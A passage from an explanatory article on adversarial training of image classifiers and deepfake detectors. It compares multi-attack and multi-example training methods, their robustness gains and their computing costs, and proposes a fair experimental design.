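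A ten-step PGD test also isn't enough to show whether the RGD-trained networks' gains are real. It may overstate the robustness of an ordinary PGD-trained network by only a few points, but the error can be much larger for a new training method. Dong and colleagues tested a network trained with feature scattering, which perturbs a batch of images jointly. They measured 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but 37.40% when the network had to classify an image correctly under every attack they tried. The RGD-trained networks need a similar test against a range of attacks.

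RGD training is also a test of gradient values, with no extra examples per image. Only the changing weights produce variety.

### Mixing different attack types

Another way to add variety is to train on several types of attack. PGD and a simulated snowstorm allow different kinds of changes to the image, whereas several PGD examples are all limited by the same perturbation budget.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of manipulated faces on mixtures of attacks. They used FGSM, PGD and FPBA, an attack that also alters an image's frequency patterns, all with a budget of 9/255. Adversarial images made up 20% of every training set and were divided equally among the attacks, so adding an attack did not increase their number. The 2016 MNIST experiment did not control for the number of adversarial images.

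When the test attacks used the same detector design and dataset as the training, their average success rate was 85.7% without adversarial training, 20.2% after training on PGD alone and 1.1% after training on all three types. But Serrano and colleagues made the test examples on the original detectors, before adversarial training. The 1.1%, like the 14.85% on MNIST, therefore measures resistance to previously made examples of the types used in training.

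They also left one attack out of training and tested on it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five detectors, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attack left out | No adversarial training | Training on one other attack | Training on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 50.6% (FGSM), 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 31.1% (PGD), 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 29.5% (PGD), 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |

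Mixing helped a great deal against PGD but hardly at all against FGSM. Training on PGD alone worked better against FPBA than training on PGD and FGSM together, presumably because the mixture replaced half of the PGD examples with weaker FGSM ones.

Generating the PGD training examples on several detector designs, instead of only the one being trained, also helped. The average success rate of attacks transferred from other designs fell from 34.2% to 14.4%. However, the test examples came from the same original detectors as the training examples.

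These results did not carry over reliably to new data. On a second collection of faked videos, attacks made on the same detector design succeeded 53.0% of the time without adversarial training and 59.1% of the time after training on all three types. The trained detectors classified clean videos from that collection slightly more accurately than before, so the training had not simply made them worse overall.

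Conflicts between attacks become common as more attack types are included. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider 21 attacks, including attacks under three norm budgets and visual effects such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained under an L-infinity budget, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed under the others. The changes added up to a net loss of accuracy. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most of the visual effects, but training on the visual effects usually weakened resistance to norm-limited attacks.

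They trace the losses to the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Let $G$ be the length of the gradient of the average loss over two attacks, $\psi$ the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in training, and $c$ the largest curvature of the average loss. Moving the weights a distance $d$ then changes the average loss by at most roughly

$$-G\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac{1}{2}c\,d^2.$$

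This is negative only if $\psi$ is below 90° and $d$ is less than $2G\cos\psi/c$. With $G=1$, $c=10$ and $\psi=60°$, the limit on $d$ is 0.1. If the two attacks move the weights in conflicting directions, $\cos\psi$ is small and even a short move can do harm.

Running all 21 attacks before every update would avoid long moves towards any one of them, but would take about 21 times as much computation as running one. Picking one attack at random for each update takes far less computation, but the same attack may come up several times in a row. Wang, Wei and colleagues also run one attack per update, but choose it with a bandit algorithm, which decides which of several options to try next. The algorithm favours attacks whose recent use has lowered their own losses and those of other attacks, and gives a bonus to attacks it has seldom tried. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods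 with little computation.

### Variety against strength, images and computing cost

The next table compares several CIFAR-10 results, all with a budget of 8/255. Each row's baseline is ordinary PGD training, as reported in the same paper.

| Method | Test | Baseline | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGD, ten steps, Wide ResNet | PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 52.19% | 3.9 points |
| Contrastive, Wide ResNet-34 | PGD, 20 steps | 48.4% | 53.3% | 4.9 points |
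| Distribution, Wide ResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 50.03% | 52.18% | 2.2 points |
| Distribution, Wide ResNet-34-10, tuned recipe | PGD, 20 steps | 54.52% | 55.43% | 0.9 points |
| Random walk, Jagatap and colleagues | PGD | 56.8% | 57.23% | 0.4 points |

Training on several examples per input helps less when the baseline is stronger. The tuned PGD recipe outperforms both contrastive training and RGD training with one ordinary adversarial example per image per update, although the settings differ too much for an exact comparison. Early stopping and weight decay add almost no computation, so a researcher should tune them before trying several examples per image.

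Training on several examples per input can take a lot of computation. The slower version of distributional training needs 35 gradient calculations per image to find its examples. With the same computation, a baseline could run PGD for 35 steps, do five shorter runs, or process several times as many images. The main results from Dong and colleagues include none of these baselines. Contrastive training, however, took less time than its PGD baseline.

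A fair experiment would fix the network, the training recipe and the total number of gradient calculations, and compare four ways of spending them:

1. One long PGD run per image.
2. Five short runs per image, training only on the worst result.
3. Five short runs per image, training on the average.
4. One short run on each of five times as many images.

The researcher would then attack each trained network with AutoAttack. If averaging five runs worked better than both using the worst of the five and using the single long run, the benefit would probably come from the variety of the examples and not from a stronger attack. If it also worked better than the larger batch, training on several examples of one image would help more than training on single examples of several images. To check whether the differences between the examples matter, the researcher would repeat the runs with nearly identical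 examples, made by adding slight noise to one PGD result.
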